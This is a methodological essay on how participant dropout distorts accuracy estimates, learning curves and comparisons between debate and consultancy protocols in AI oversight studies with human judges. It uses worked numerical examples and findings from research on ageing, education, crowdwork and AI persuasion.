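Studies of ageing give some of the clearest measurements because they test people before anyone leaves. *Cohort Profile Update* reports that, among Scots born in 1921 and 1936, people who dropped out between waves had lower IQ scores at earlier waves. Illness and death can't explain all such findings. *Attrition in the Gothenburg H70 birth cohort studies* separated people who refused to continue from those who died, and the refusers also had lower cognitive scores at the start.

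The effect can be small. *Longitudinal Dopamine D2 Receptor Changes and Cerebrovascular Health in Aging* estimated the selectivity of dropout over five years at 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. If judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a shift of that size would add 1 to 1.6 points. These studies lasted for years and followed much older people than most oversight studies recruit, so they are weak evidence about judges who work for a few weeks.

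Forecasting tournaments are closer to oversight work, since forecasters give probabilities on many questions over several months. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that leaving out the least active forecasters generally improved the group's accuracy. The paper suggests that accurate forecasters also tend to be more active, but it did not test dropout directly, and practice may have made the active forecasters more accurate.

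The organisers of these tournaments also give good forecasters reasons to stay. The Good Judgment Project paid people $150 for a minimum amount of participation, regardless of accuracy, but it also published a leaderboard and promoted the top 1% to an elite group (*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, 2014). In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the organisers recruited only people with experience of repeated studies and removed participants mid-season for poor explanations. Some of the link between accuracy and staying may therefore come from the organisers' decisions.

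Experience also predicts staying. It was the strongest individual predictor in the five-session experiment, and Jones reports that each additional 1,000 approved submissions on Prolific was associated with 23% higher odds of finishing. But experienced participants are not necessarily more accurate.

Competitive programmers show the opposite pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared 6,690 programmers who passed an activity filter with 3,729 who did not. The excluded programmers had a higher average rating before ChatGPT's release (1,642 against 1,459), although their ratings rose less afterwards. They had not dropped out of an experiment, and the ratings don't show why they were less active. But a study that recruits judges from a law school or a debating team could lose its best judges first, because they are likely to be the busiest.

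## How does dropout make judges look more accurate or faster to learn?

The evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger judges are more likely to drop out, so it helps to know how much error each pattern would cause. Dropout can shift average accuracy, and it can also make a learning curve, which plots accuracy against session, rise or fall even when no judge has changed.

### The size of the error in one group

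Give each judge two numbers. A is the judge's accuracy, and R is 1 if the judge stays and 0 if the judge leaves. Write E( ) for an average over every judge who began, so that E(A) is the whole group's average accuracy and E(R) is the share who stay. To find the stayers' average, multiply each judge's A by R, which turns the leavers' accuracy into zero, and divide the total by the number of stayers. The result is E(AR) / E(R). Subtracting the whole group's average gives the error:

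stayers' mean − everyone's mean = [E(AR) − E(A) × E(R)] / E(R) = Cov(A, R) / E(R)

The part in square brackets is Cov(A, R), the covariance of accuracy and staying. It is positive if more accurate judges are more likely to stay, negative if they are more likely to leave, and zero if staying has no linear relation to accuracy.

In the earlier example, five of the ten judges are right 80% of the time, five are right 60% of the time, and three of the weaker five leave. E(A) and E(R) are both 0.70, and E(AR) is (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.52. The covariance is therefore 0.52 − 0.49 = 0.03, and dividing it by E(R) gives an error of 4.3 percentage points.

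Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this formula for any average that researchers calculate from part of a population. It is exact and needs no assumptions, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Meng also writes it as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between accuracy and staying, f is the share who stay, and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across judges. If some of the ten judges had been right 75% of the time and the rest 65%, σ and the error would both have halved.

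Neither version includes the number of judges, so a study with 1,000 judges and the same pattern of dropout would have the same 4.3-point error, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong figure. Meng gives an extreme example from the 2016 US presidential election. The estimated correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in a large survey was only about −0.005, but answers from 2.3 million voters would still have measured his support no better than a true random sample of about 400.

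A third way to write the error is the share who leave multiplied by the gap between the stayers' average and the leavers' average. A high dropout rate can therefore do less harm than a low one if the gap is smaller. *Personalized Multimodal Feedback Using Multiple External Representations* (2026) reports two groups of school physics students who took a test at the start. In the first group, 351 of 423 students finished, and the finishers had scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the rest. In the second, only 310 of 925 finished, but the gap was 0.03, too small to detect. Multiplying each gap by the share lost gives an error in the average starting score of about 0.05 standard deviations in the first group and 0.02 in the second, even though the second group lost nearly four times the share of students.

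The same arithmetic applies to surveys of the general public. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the resulting bias. It also describes two versions of one survey, with response rates of 25% and 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons.

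### A learning curve without any learning

Suppose 100 judges start a study with six sessions. Half of them are right 60% of the time in every session, and the other half 80% of the time. After each session, 70% of the weaker judges still in the study return for the next one, compared with 90% of the stronger judges. The table gives expected numbers, so some are fractions.

| Session | Weaker judges present | Stronger judges present | Average accuracy of those present | Average accuracy of completers |
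|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 35 | 45 | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 17.2 | 36.5 | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 12.0 | 32.8 | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| 6 | 8.4 | 29.5 | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Average accuracy rises by 5.6 points although nobody learns anything. Plotting the fourth column would give a smooth curve that flattens slightly towards the end, much as real learning curves do. The rise is more than half the ten-point advantage that debate has shown over consultancy.

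Researchers can find the source of a rise by splitting the change in average accuracy between two neighbouring sessions into two parts. The first is the change within judges, which is the returning judges' accuracy in the new session minus their accuracy in the old one. The second is the change in who is present, which is the returning judges' accuracy in the old session minus the average for everyone who attended that session. This second part is the covariance formula applied to the old session. Between sessions one and two, the 80 returning judges average 71.25% both times, while everyone who attended session one averages 70%. The change within judges is therefore zero, and the change in who is present is 71.25 − 70 = 1.25 points. The later steps add 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 points, again entirely from who is present.

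When judges really do improve, dropout adds to the measured gain. If every judge gained one percentage point per session, the true improvement by session six would be five points, but the recorded average would rise from 70% to 80.6%. Dropout would account for the other 5.6 points, about half of the apparent learning.

Plotting only the completers removes the false slope, since the same 38 judges supply every point on the curve. But the curve still overstates the starting group's accuracy, because the completers averaged 75.6% from the first session, 5.6 points above that group. Pooling every verdict from all six sessions gives an average of 72.3%, a smaller overestimate, because the early sessions still include many of the weaker judges. Deliberately removing weak judges, as some debate studies have done, raises the average in the same way.

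The completers' slope also matches the whole group's slope only if the leavers would have learned at the same rate. Suppose the stronger judges gain one point per session and the weaker judges gain nothing. The full starting group would have improved by an average of half a point per session, but the completers improve by an average of nearly 0.8 because more than three-quarters of them are stronger judges.

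*A Glimpse Far into the Future* shows how a curve can have a trustworthy slope but an unrepresentative level. It followed each crowd worker from their first task to their last, so the curve included the same workers throughout. Workers who checked questions and answers about images agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, almost no change after many hours of practice. But this curve covers only the 177 workers who completed at least 100 tasks, out of 3,913 who did any, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the other 95% were.

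The six-session example loses 62% of its judges, which is high for a paid study with weekly sessions. If 94% of weaker judges and 98% of stronger judges returned each time, 82% would finish and the false rise would be only about one point. That error would matter little for a claimed ten-point improvement, but it could account for a third of a claimed three-point improvement.

Changes in who takes part can also create or hide trends over much longer periods. The National Research Council describes American surveys in which estimated volunteering rates did not decline, although other measures of community involvement did. People who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, volunteers probably made up a growing share of respondents. This could have hidden a real decline in volunteering.

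### When the best learners leave first

If stronger judges are more likely to leave, the error reverses. With the example's two return rates swapped, so that 90% of the weaker judges and 70% of the stronger ones come back each time, average accuracy falls from 70% to 64.4%. If every judge also gained a point per session, the recorded average would move only from 70% to 69.4%, and the study would appear to show that practice has no effect.

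Educational software often produces this pattern by design, because it moves students on once they have mastered a skill. The students still practising after ten attempts are those who found the skill hard. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this "mastery attrition bias". When Murray and colleagues took learning curves that looked flat and plotted different groups of students separately, they found learning in about 70% of the skills. An oversight study would have the same problem if it excused judges from further training once they reached a target score.

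Lee and colleagues also tested how much estimates of learning depend on the amount of practice analysed. They reanalysed 26 educational datasets with about 7,000 students and 1.3 million attempts. An influential earlier analysis of these data had found that students differ greatly in what they know at the start but learn at very similar rates. Its model fits a straight line to each student's log-odds of answering correctly as they practise a skill. The line's starting height represents initial knowledge, and its slope represents the learning rate.

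Lee and colleagues refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which they could do for 20 of the datasets. The typical dataset's estimates changed as follows.

| Estimate | Median change with only the first ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Spread of initial knowledge between students | −1.5% |
| Average learning rate | +18% |
| Spread of learning rates between students | +118% |

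The estimate of initial knowledge barely changed because every student makes a first attempt, but the slope depends on how many attempts each student makes. People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line fitted to ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to a hundred. The students who practise longest also supply most of the data. In one online course, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the attempts.

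The researchers then compared sequences of up to ten attempts with longer ones, in the nine datasets with enough of both. The average learning rate was higher in the short sequences in all nine datasets, and at least twice as high in seven. They do not try to separate the effect of flattening curves from that of who stops early. In a study of judges, either effect is enough to make a slope from two sessions incomparable with a slope from six. A protocol whose judges leave early could appear to teach faster only because its data come from the steepest part of the curve.

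### Leaving after an unlucky score

In the six-session example, whether judges left depended on their actual skill. Judges may instead leave in response to their latest score, which is partly luck. That would change which learning curve researchers can trust.

Suppose every judge has a 70% chance of getting each question right, answers ten questions in session one, and leaves if they get fewer than six right. About 15% of the judges will leave, having averaged 46% through bad luck alone. Those who stay will have averaged 74.2% in session one. In session two they will average about 70%, because they are no more skilled than the judges who left and their good luck doesn't carry over. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to their usual level the next time.

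A completers-only curve would therefore fall by about four points although nobody got worse. If every judge had improved by four points between the sessions, the curve would be flat and would not show the learning. The average of everyone present is correct here, at 70% in both sessions, although it was the misleading curve in the six-session example.

The difference comes from what A stands for in the covariance formula. If A is the score in session one, it is related to staying, and the formula gives the error of 4.2 points. If A is the judge's underlying accuracy, the covariance is zero because who left depended on luck.

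Longer sessions reduce the problem because luck has less influence on the score. With forty questions and the same 60% cut-off, only about 6% of these judges would leave, and the stayers' first-session average would be 71.0%. In one of the datasets in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, workers' average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of the work with a typical error of 3.4 points. Those five tasks contained about 70 questions and answers, so a first session of ten questions would predict later accuracy much less reliably.

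Agarwal and colleagues found that players tended to stop after an unusually high score, which reverses the effect. If the equally skilled judges left after getting nine or ten questions right, those who stayed would have averaged 66.2% in session one and would return to 70% in session two. A curve that included only completers would then show a false improvement.

Something similar may explain an earlier finding about the same game. Players who spread their first ten games over more than a day averaged higher scores than those who played all ten within a day, and the researchers took this as evidence that rest helps learning. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the last game before a break tends to be a peak in score, so ten games spread over several sittings may include more peaks than ten games in one sitting. Once they accounted for when players stopped, the apparent benefit of rest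 mostly disappeared.

Real judges differ in skill and have lucky and unlucky sessions, so both effects can occur together. Suppose half of the judges are right 60% of the time, half are right 80% of the time, and any judge who gets fewer than six of the first ten questions right leaves. The last row of this table shows the result. In every row, the true average accuracy of the judges who started is 70% in both sessions.

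| Judges | Who leaves after session one | Everyone present, sessions one and two | Only judges who did both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 60%, half 80% | 30% of the weaker, 10% of the stronger | 70.0% → 71.3% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| All 70% | Those with fewer than six right | 70.0% → 70.0% | 74.2% → 70.0% |
| All 70% | Those with nine or ten right | 70.0% → 70.0% | 66.2% → 70.0% |
| Half 60%, half 80% | Those with fewer than six right | 70.0% → 72.1% | 76.5% → 72.1% |

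In the last case, the full data would show judges improving by two points, while data from the completers alone would show them getting worse by more than four. Both results would be wrong about learning, and both analyses would overstate the original group's accuracy in session two. Statistical models that use each judge's earlier scores can help correct these errors, but only under assumptions about why judges left.

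In an experiment in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, crowd workers left in response to their scores. The researchers asked 1,134 workers to decide whether short descriptions matched images, and included test questions with known answers. Each worker's rating was the percentage they got right on the last 30 test questions. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a required rating of 96% or 70%, and to seeing or not seeing their own rating. When workers could see that they needed 96%, 200 of the 267 stopped after falling below it. When the requirement was 70%, almost all who fell below it carried on.

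The requirement had no significant effect on accuracy. Among workers who could see their ratings, average accuracy was 95.2% with the strict requirement and 93.6% with the lenient one. Selective quitting would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap could also be due to chance. Many of the workers who left were probably unlucky rather than careless. A rating of 96% allows only one mistake in 30 questions, and the median worker in the researchers' pilot was right 95.5% of the time. A worker with that accuracy would make two or more mistakes in about 39% of sets of 30 questions.

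### When questions drop out instead of judges

Missing questions can distort an average in the same way as missing judges. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* documents a case in which the judges were seven AI models. The models decided whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first independently and then over three rounds of debate in which they saw one another's verdicts and reasons. The researcher could check every majority decision by running the code.

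Unreadable answers reduced the number of usable cases from 600 to 323 after one round, then to 300 and 291. One model was involved in 256 of the first 277 losses, so a single unreliable judge was enough to remove more than 40% of the cases. A human study would run the same risk if it analysed only questions that every judge answered.

The panel was closely divided on a far larger share of the missing cases than of the rest. It was also less accurate on them. Before the debate, its majority decision was right on 70.8% of the cases that dropped out in the first round and 92.0% of those that remained.

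The study mainly examined agreement. The panel was unanimous on 25.0% of all 600 cases before the debate and on 93.8% of the 323 surviving cases after one round, an apparent rise of almost 69 points. But the surviving cases had started at 38.7%, so about 14 points of that rise came from losing contested cases. Most of the effect was real, since unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round among the 291 cases that lasted through every round.

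The panel was right on 82.2% of the original 600 cases before the debate and on 92.4% of the final 291 afterwards. Nearly all of this ten-point difference came from the loss of cases, so comparing the two figures would greatly overstate how much debate improved accuracy. On the same 291 cases, the panel had already been right 91.8% of the time before the debate, and the debate corrected two decisions.

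The researcher avoided this mistake by comparing the same cases before and after, which is equivalent to using a completers-only curve. The level is still too high, as it is with completers, because the 291 remaining cases were easier than the original 600. The study also cannot show how debate would have affected the contested cases it lost.

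## How does dropout distort a comparison between protocols?

Different protocols may drive away different people, and the judges who remain are then no longer the comparable groups that random assignment created. If dropout instead raised measured accuracy by the same amount in every arm, the differences between arms would not change.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*, work out what such a comparison estimates. Let Y(1) be a judge's accuracy under debate and Y(0) the same judge's accuracy under consultancy. R(1) is 1 if the judge would stay in the debate arm, and R(0) is 1 if the judge would stay in the consultancy arm. In a large study, the difference between the remaining judges' averages comes close to

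E[Y(1) | R(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | R(0) = 1]

The vertical bar means "among those for whom". The first average covers judges who would stay under debate, and the second covers judges who would stay under consultancy. If these are different people, the result mixes the effect of the protocol with the difference between the groups.

### Two equally good protocols

Suppose two arms each start with 50 judges who are right 60% of the time and 50 who are right 80% of the time. The protocols are equally good, so the true difference is zero.

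| Pattern of dropout | Weaker and stronger judges who stay, arm A | Weaker and stronger judges who stay, arm B | Average in A | Average in B | B's false lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B loses more weak judges | 90%, 90% | 50%, 90% | 70.0% | 72.9% | +2.9 points |
| Equal rates, different leavers | 70%, 90% | 90%, 70% | 71.3% | 68.8% | −2.5 points |
| Same pattern in both arms | 70%, 90% | 70%, 90% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 0 |
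| B loses three times as many | 70%, 90% | 35%, 45% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 0 |

In the first row, arm B appears better only because half of its weaker judges dropped out. The same dropout can also hide a real benefit. If arm A's protocol raised every judge's accuracy by five points, the study would record 75.0% for arm A and 72.9% for arm B, a difference of less than half the true gain. A protocol can look worse because it helps struggling judges stay in the study.

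Lo and colleagues classify participants by whether they would provide a result in both arms, neither, or only one. If everyone in the first row who would stay in arm B would also stay in arm A, then each arm began with 70 judges who would stay under either protocol. These judges average 72.9% in both arms, so comparing only them would correctly show no difference. But arm A still contains 20 weaker judges who would have left arm B, and the researchers cannot tell which ones they are.

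A comparison can be biased even when dropout rates are equal, as the second row shows. Each arm loses 20 judges, but arm A loses mostly weaker ones and arm B mostly stronger ones. The resulting error is a quarter of the ten-point lead that debate has shown over consultancy.

In the last two rows, both averages are too high, but the errors cancel. *To adjust or not to adjust?* (2021) gives the exact condition for a closely related problem, where researchers leave out people whose background information is missing. The comparison is correct if both arms have the same error, which is again the share lost multiplied by the gap between the stayers' and leavers' averages.

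In the third row, each arm loses 20% of its judges, and stayers score 6.25 points higher than leavers, so each arm's average is 1.25 points too high. In the fourth row, arm B loses 60% of its judges, but its stayers score only about 2.1 points higher than its leavers, so the error is the same.

The bias from dropout is less likely to cancel out between arms when a protocol helps some judges more than others. Suppose half the judges are weaker and half are stronger, and debate adds ten points for the weaker judges and nothing for the stronger ones, so the true average gain is five points. If 70% of the weaker judges and 90% of the stronger judges stay in both arms, the recorded gain is 4.4 points. That is the correct average for the judges who would stay, but it understates the average gain for everyone who began.

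### A gap that grows with each session

A small difference in who returns can build up over many sessions. Suppose arm B loses judges as in the earlier six-session example, while in arm A 90% of each kind of judge come back each time. Average accuracy in arm A stays at 70%, so arm B's false lead grows from 1.3 points in session two to 5.6 in session six, and judges seem to learn faster under arm B's protocol. A study that reported only the last session, to show how trained judges perform, would include the largest error.

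*Mind training, stress and behaviour* describes a mindfulness experiment in which attendance diverged between the groups over time. It began with 67 people in the treatment group and 72 in the control group. In session six, 25% of the treatment group and 15% of the control group were absent, rising to 42% and 29% in session seven.

### How unequal dropout has produced false findings

Zhou and Fishbach (2016) showed in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* that unequal dropout can badly mislead researchers. In their first study, they ran standard social psychology tasks online and found dropout rates of 30% to 50%. In their second, they used unequal dropout to produce the plainly false conclusions that recalling a few happy events takes more effort than recalling many, and that imagining applying eyeliner causes weight loss.

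Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, a magazine article about the research, that participants had to write about either eyeliner or aftershave, and many quit when they saw the task. Women made up 43% of those who finished the eyeliner task and 30% of those who finished the aftershave task. The eyeliner group weighed about 23 pounds less on average. The 13-point difference in the share of women can't explain the whole gap, because the men would have to be about 177 pounds heavier than the women on average. Chance, other differences between the people who stayed, or an error in the reported figures must account for the rest.

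The third study is more worrying because its false conclusion was believable. The researchers asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them explain it in writing, and then asked everyone again. Explaining their position appeared to make people more favourable to gun control. According to Collins, 36% of the people asked for an explanation dropped out, while nobody in the other group did, and most of those who left opposed gun control.

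Suppose half of a group opposes gun control, 36% of the group drops out, and three-quarters of those who leave are opponents. Opposition among those who remain would fall from 50% to 36%, although nobody had changed their mind. Comparing each person's first and second answers would avoid this error. An oversight study can make a similar comparison if judges answer some questions under identical conditions before they are assigned to a protocol.

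Participants who leave the harder arm are not always weak or reluctant. In *Data Replicada #6*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2020) repeated an experiment on whether thinking about scarcity makes people rely less on price when judging quality. One group wrote about three times when resources were scarce, and the other wrote about three things they had done the previous week. Everyone then rated ten computer monitors from their prices alone.

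Many more people quit the scarcity task. Of those who finished it, 23.4% had given careless written answers, compared with 11.1% in the other group. Careless participants' ratings followed price much less closely, and their larger share in the scarcity group was enough to create a small but statistically significant effect (d = 0.15, or 0.15 standard deviations). The effect did not appear among people who had followed the instructions. Joe and Leif suggest that honest participants left because they couldn't think of three examples, while careless ones typed anything and stayed. If a demanding oversight protocol drove away conscientious judges in the same way, it would look less accurate than it is.

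The original researchers replied that careless answers were equally common in both groups of their own study. In a further experiment with 1,556 people, Joe and Leif also found that unequal dropout did not reproduce a false effect they had seen on another measure. In a third experiment, they gave some participants a tedious counting task before assignment to discourage people likely to quit. Total dropout fell sharply, but many more people still left the scarcity group than the other group.

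### Unequal losses in experiments with AI

Two recent experiments show how a conversation with an AI system can affect who stays in a study. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They assigned half of the participants to a dialogue in which an AI system tried to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, a quarter to a conversation with an AI system about cats and dogs, and a quarter to read a list of facts. The percentages below are approximate because they assume that each group was exactly its planned size.

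| Experiment | Lost from the persuasive dialogue | Lost from the dialogue about pets | Lost from the list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32 (8%) | 3 (2%) | 0 |
| Kirk | 28 (3%) | 12 (2%) | 3 (under 1%) |

The differences in dropout were statistically significant in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.027), but the patterns differed. In the Trump experiment, the persuasive dialogue lost about five times the share of participants that the dialogue about pets did. In the Kirk experiment, the two dialogues lost similar shares, although the raw counts were 28 and 12, because the persuasive arm was twice as large. The clearest difference there was between participants who had a conversation and those who read a list.

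These losses are unlikely to explain the main result. The persuasive dialogue reduced belief by about seven points more on a 100-point scale than the dialogue about pets did. If 8% of an arm leaves, the leavers would have to differ from the stayers by more than 80 points to produce that effect. The leavers' starting beliefs were not measurably different from the stayers', and in the Trump experiment the leavers reported slightly more trust in AI.

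Dropout between sessions mattered more. About a month after the Kirk experiment, 872 of the 1,042 participants who had held conspiratorial views returned for a second survey. Those from the persuasive arm scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs (p = 0.044). But there was some evidence that whether participants returned depended on their arm and on their belief after the first session. When Costello and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of participants less likely to return, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.16).

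The overall dropout rate can stay low and stable while dropout becomes uneven between arms. In *Just the Facts*, which also tested AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, 2.9% of participants dropped out of the first study and 2.8% out of the second. Dropout was similar across arms in the first study. In the second, it was 3.7% in the standard dialogue arm and under 1% in each of the other two, excluding people whose AI system had failed at the start.

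The experiment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* is closer to oversight because participants judged whether claims were true. The researchers randomly assigned them to five arms. In the two arms with a long briefing on persuasion techniques, 83% and 86% of participants finished, compared with 92% or 93% in the other three. The people who finished the long briefings averaged 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5 on a reasoning test, while the other arms averaged 3.0 to 3.2. This difference could be chance, but if it was real, it would tend to make the briefings look more effective than they were. The full briefing did not significantly improve judgement across all claims, so dropout did not create a false headline result here.

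Unequal dropout may not be a serious problem in most online experiments. *Competition and moral behavior* compared a competitive condition with a control condition in 45 experimental designs. Dropout averaged 7.9% under competition and 8.6% in the control condition. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in four designs, where about two would be expected by chance. In most of the experiments with clearly unequal dropout, one group had a longer, harder or stranger task. Horton and colleagues add that online participants may be able to inspect a condition before deciding whether to take part. Debate and consultancy differ in reading load and difficulty, so researchers should not assume that their dropout rates will match.

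### Separate arms

When each judge works under only one protocol, any judge who leaves after assignment can unbalance the comparison. Group protocols are more vulnerable to dropout because one absence can prevent the others from finishing. Carro and colleagues, for example, had groups of two to four people deliberate with a neutral coordinator. If each member of a four-person group has a 5% chance of not turning up, about 19% of such groups will be incomplete.

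When researchers pair similar participants and assign one from each pair to each arm, they can discard the whole pair if either participant leaves. This works if they pair judges by skill, only weaker judges leave, and the protocol helps everyone equally. But if debate mainly helps weaker judges, discarding their pairs gives too much weight to stronger judges and understates the average benefit. Bai and colleagues found limited evidence that discarding pairs protects against attrition bias in general. In one dataset they reanalysed, where average attrition was only 1.4%, discarding the incomplete pairs instead of keeping them changed the estimated effects by an average of 14%.

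### Every judge using every protocol

Researchers can instead have each judge work under both protocols, with half starting on debate and half on consultancy so that practice doesn't favour either one. A judge who leaves before giving any verdicts is then missing from the results for both protocols. This changes which judges the comparison describes, but it doesn't give either protocol a better group of judges.

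Half-finished rotations are harder to deal with. Suppose 50 judges start with debate and 50 with consultancy, and each judge is assigned ten questions under each protocol. The protocols are equally good, and only judges who started with consultancy leave. The table shows what happens when they leave because of low skill and when they leave because of bad luck.

| Judges | Who leaves after starting with consultancy | All verdicts, debate and consultancy | Only judges who did both, debate and consultancy |
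|---|---|---|---|
| Half 60%, half 80% | 10 of the 25 weaker judges | 71.1%, 70.0% | 71.1%, 71.1% |
| All 70% | Those with fewer than six right | 70.0%, 70.0% | 70.0%, 71.9% |

In the first row, using every verdict falsely puts debate ahead because ten weak judges contribute only to consultancy. Restricting the analysis to judges who did both protocols removes this error. In the second row, the same restriction wrongly makes debate appear almost two points worse, because the judges who stayed after consultancy had scored too high there by luck.

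The World Bank's *Econometrics Sandbox* notes that researchers are often advised to analyse only people with complete data, although it is unclear what assumptions would make this less biased than using everyone. In rotated studies, whether it is less biased depends partly on whether judges leave because of their skill or their latest score.

Losing judges from one order also means that practice no longer helps both protocols equally. In the first row, 50 judges complete debate then consultancy, but only 40 complete the reverse order. If practice adds four points in the second half, it raises the average for consultancy by about 0.4 points more than the average for debate. Researchers can remove this particular error by calculating the difference between protocols separately for each order, then averaging the two results.

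### Arms run at different times

If researchers run consultancy first and debate later, dropout between the two phases has the same effect as losing judges from the debate arm alone. If 30% of the weaker judges and 10% of the stronger ones left in between, equally good protocols would average 70.0% for consultancy and 71.3% for debate. The remaining judges would also have more practice. Any replacements may differ in skill and will have less experience.

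A change in the pool of judges can go unnoticed when each protocol has the same amount of data. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has the same number of sessions for each protocol, although a quarter of the judges took part only in consultancy. The pool of judges in Michael and colleagues' study also changed before they introduced consultancy.

Running both arms in every phase protects the comparison from changes in recruitment or pay. Recchia and colleagues ran both arms in both waves, but changed their payment terms and research rules in between. If they had run only the control arm in the first wave and only the research questions in the second, they would have found a one-point gain from the extra help, although the full comparison showed no benefit.

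## How can one tell whether dropout has biased a result?

Researchers cannot test directly for bias from dropout, because they would need the scores of the judges who left. They can look for two warning signs: dropout rates that differ between arms, and differences in starting skill between the judges who stayed and those who left. Both checks need more judges than most multi-session oversight studies have had, so in a small study, passing them is weak evidence that dropout did not bias the result.

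### Comparing rates and comparing people

*Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2019) reviewed 96 randomised field experiments in economics. In the paper's 2023 version, 45% of these experiments had lost more than 15% of their participants. Of the experiments that lost at least 1%, 79% compared dropout rates between arms and 61% compared participants' characteristics.

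Let T be 1 for a judge in the debate arm and 0 for one in the consultancy arm. As before, R is 1 for a judge who stays and 0 for one who leaves. The test of dropout rates has the null hypothesis

P(R = 0 | T = 1) = P(R = 0 | T = 0)

Equal dropout rates do not guarantee comparable groups, and Ghanem and colleagues show that unequal rates do not prove bias. If consultancy sessions were held at a less convenient hour, for example, that arm might lose more judges even though those who left were no better or worse than those who stayed.

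Comparing the judges themselves is more informative, but it requires a baseline, Y₀, which is a measure of accuracy taken before random assignment. The right hypothesis depends on whom the result is supposed to describe. For a fair comparison of protocols among the judges who stayed, the hypothesis is

E[Y₀ | T, R] = E[Y₀ | R]

This means that stayers have the same average baseline in both arms, and so do leavers. For a result that holds for everyone who began, all four groups must have the same average:

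E[Y₀ | T, R] = E[Y₀]

Ghanem and colleagues also give stricter versions, in which the groups must match in their whole distribution of scores.

They illustrate the difference with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families on condition that their children attended school. Follow-up surveys lost 18% of the children. Among those who remained, 87.8% of the treatment group and 87.4% of the control group had been enrolled in school at the start. Among those lost, the figures were 61.5% and 60.5%. The arms were still comparable, but the results described children who were much more likely to have been in school than those lost. Losses were similar for adult employment, but there the treatment and control groups had similar employment rates at the start, both among those who remained and among those lost. A study of judges should likewise run the check separately for accuracy and calibration,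 because dropout may distort only one of them.

The next table applies these checks to the four invented dropout patterns, in which protocols A and B are equally good. It assumes a study so large that chance does not affect the results.

| Pattern of dropout | Dropout in A and B | Stayers' baseline in A and B | Leavers' baseline in A and B | B's false lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B loses more weak judges | 10%, 30% | 70.0%, 72.9% | 70.0%, 63.3% | +2.9 points |
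| Equal rates, different leavers | 20%, 20% | 71.3%, 68.8% | 65.0%, 75.0% | −2.5 points |
| Same pattern in both arms | 20%, 20% | 71.3%, 71.3% | 65.0%, 65.0% | 0 |
| B loses three times as many | 20%, 60% | 71.3%, 71.3% | 65.0%, 69.2% | 0 |

Comparing dropout rates misses the bias when the arms lose equal numbers of different kinds of judges, and wrongly suggests bias when arm B loses three times as many. Comparing baselines detects both of the biased cases. When both arms have the same pattern of dropout, the gap between stayers and leavers shows that each arm's recorded accuracy is too high. But comparing baselines also wrongly suggests bias when B loses three times as many, because the leavers differ between arms even though the stayers match. The stayers match only because of the exact numbers invented for this example.

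Most economists who compare characteristics look only at the people who stayed. Of the experiments with such a test, 76% tested an average of 17 characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. With 17 independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 58%. Ghanem and colleagues recommend choosing a few relevant characteristics in advance.

### Finding a baseline for judges

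Judges in oversight studies cannot answer the questions alone, so nearly all of them would score close to 50% on a test without an adviser, and the scores would not measure skill. A better baseline is a practice session before random assignment, in which every judge works under the same protocol. A reading or reasoning test is a weaker substitute, useful only as far as it predicts accuracy with an adviser.

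First-session accuracy is easier to obtain, but it reflects judges' use of their assigned protocol. Researchers can still use it to compare leavers with stayers within each arm. But if they compare stayers' first-session scores across arms, they cannot separate a difference in skill from the effect of debate or consultancy.

Luck can also distort a comparison of first-session scores between judges who leave and judges who stay. If judges leave after an unlucky first session, they will look weaker than those who stay, even when the two groups are equally skilled. Using a separate practice score that judges do not see avoids most of this problem.

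### Why small studies usually pass

Suppose debate loses 20% of its judges and consultancy loses 40%. Suppose also that the judges who remain in one arm are five points more accurate at baseline than those who remain in the other. That gap is enough to create or hide half of debate's usual lead. The baseline is a practice session of 20 questions, and judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points. The table gives the approximate chance that each test produces a p-value below 0.05, using Fisher's exact test for the dropout rates and a t-test for the baselines.

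| Judges assigned, both arms | Chance of detecting the difference in dropout | Chance of detecting the five-point baseline gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% |
| 180 | 80% | 50% |

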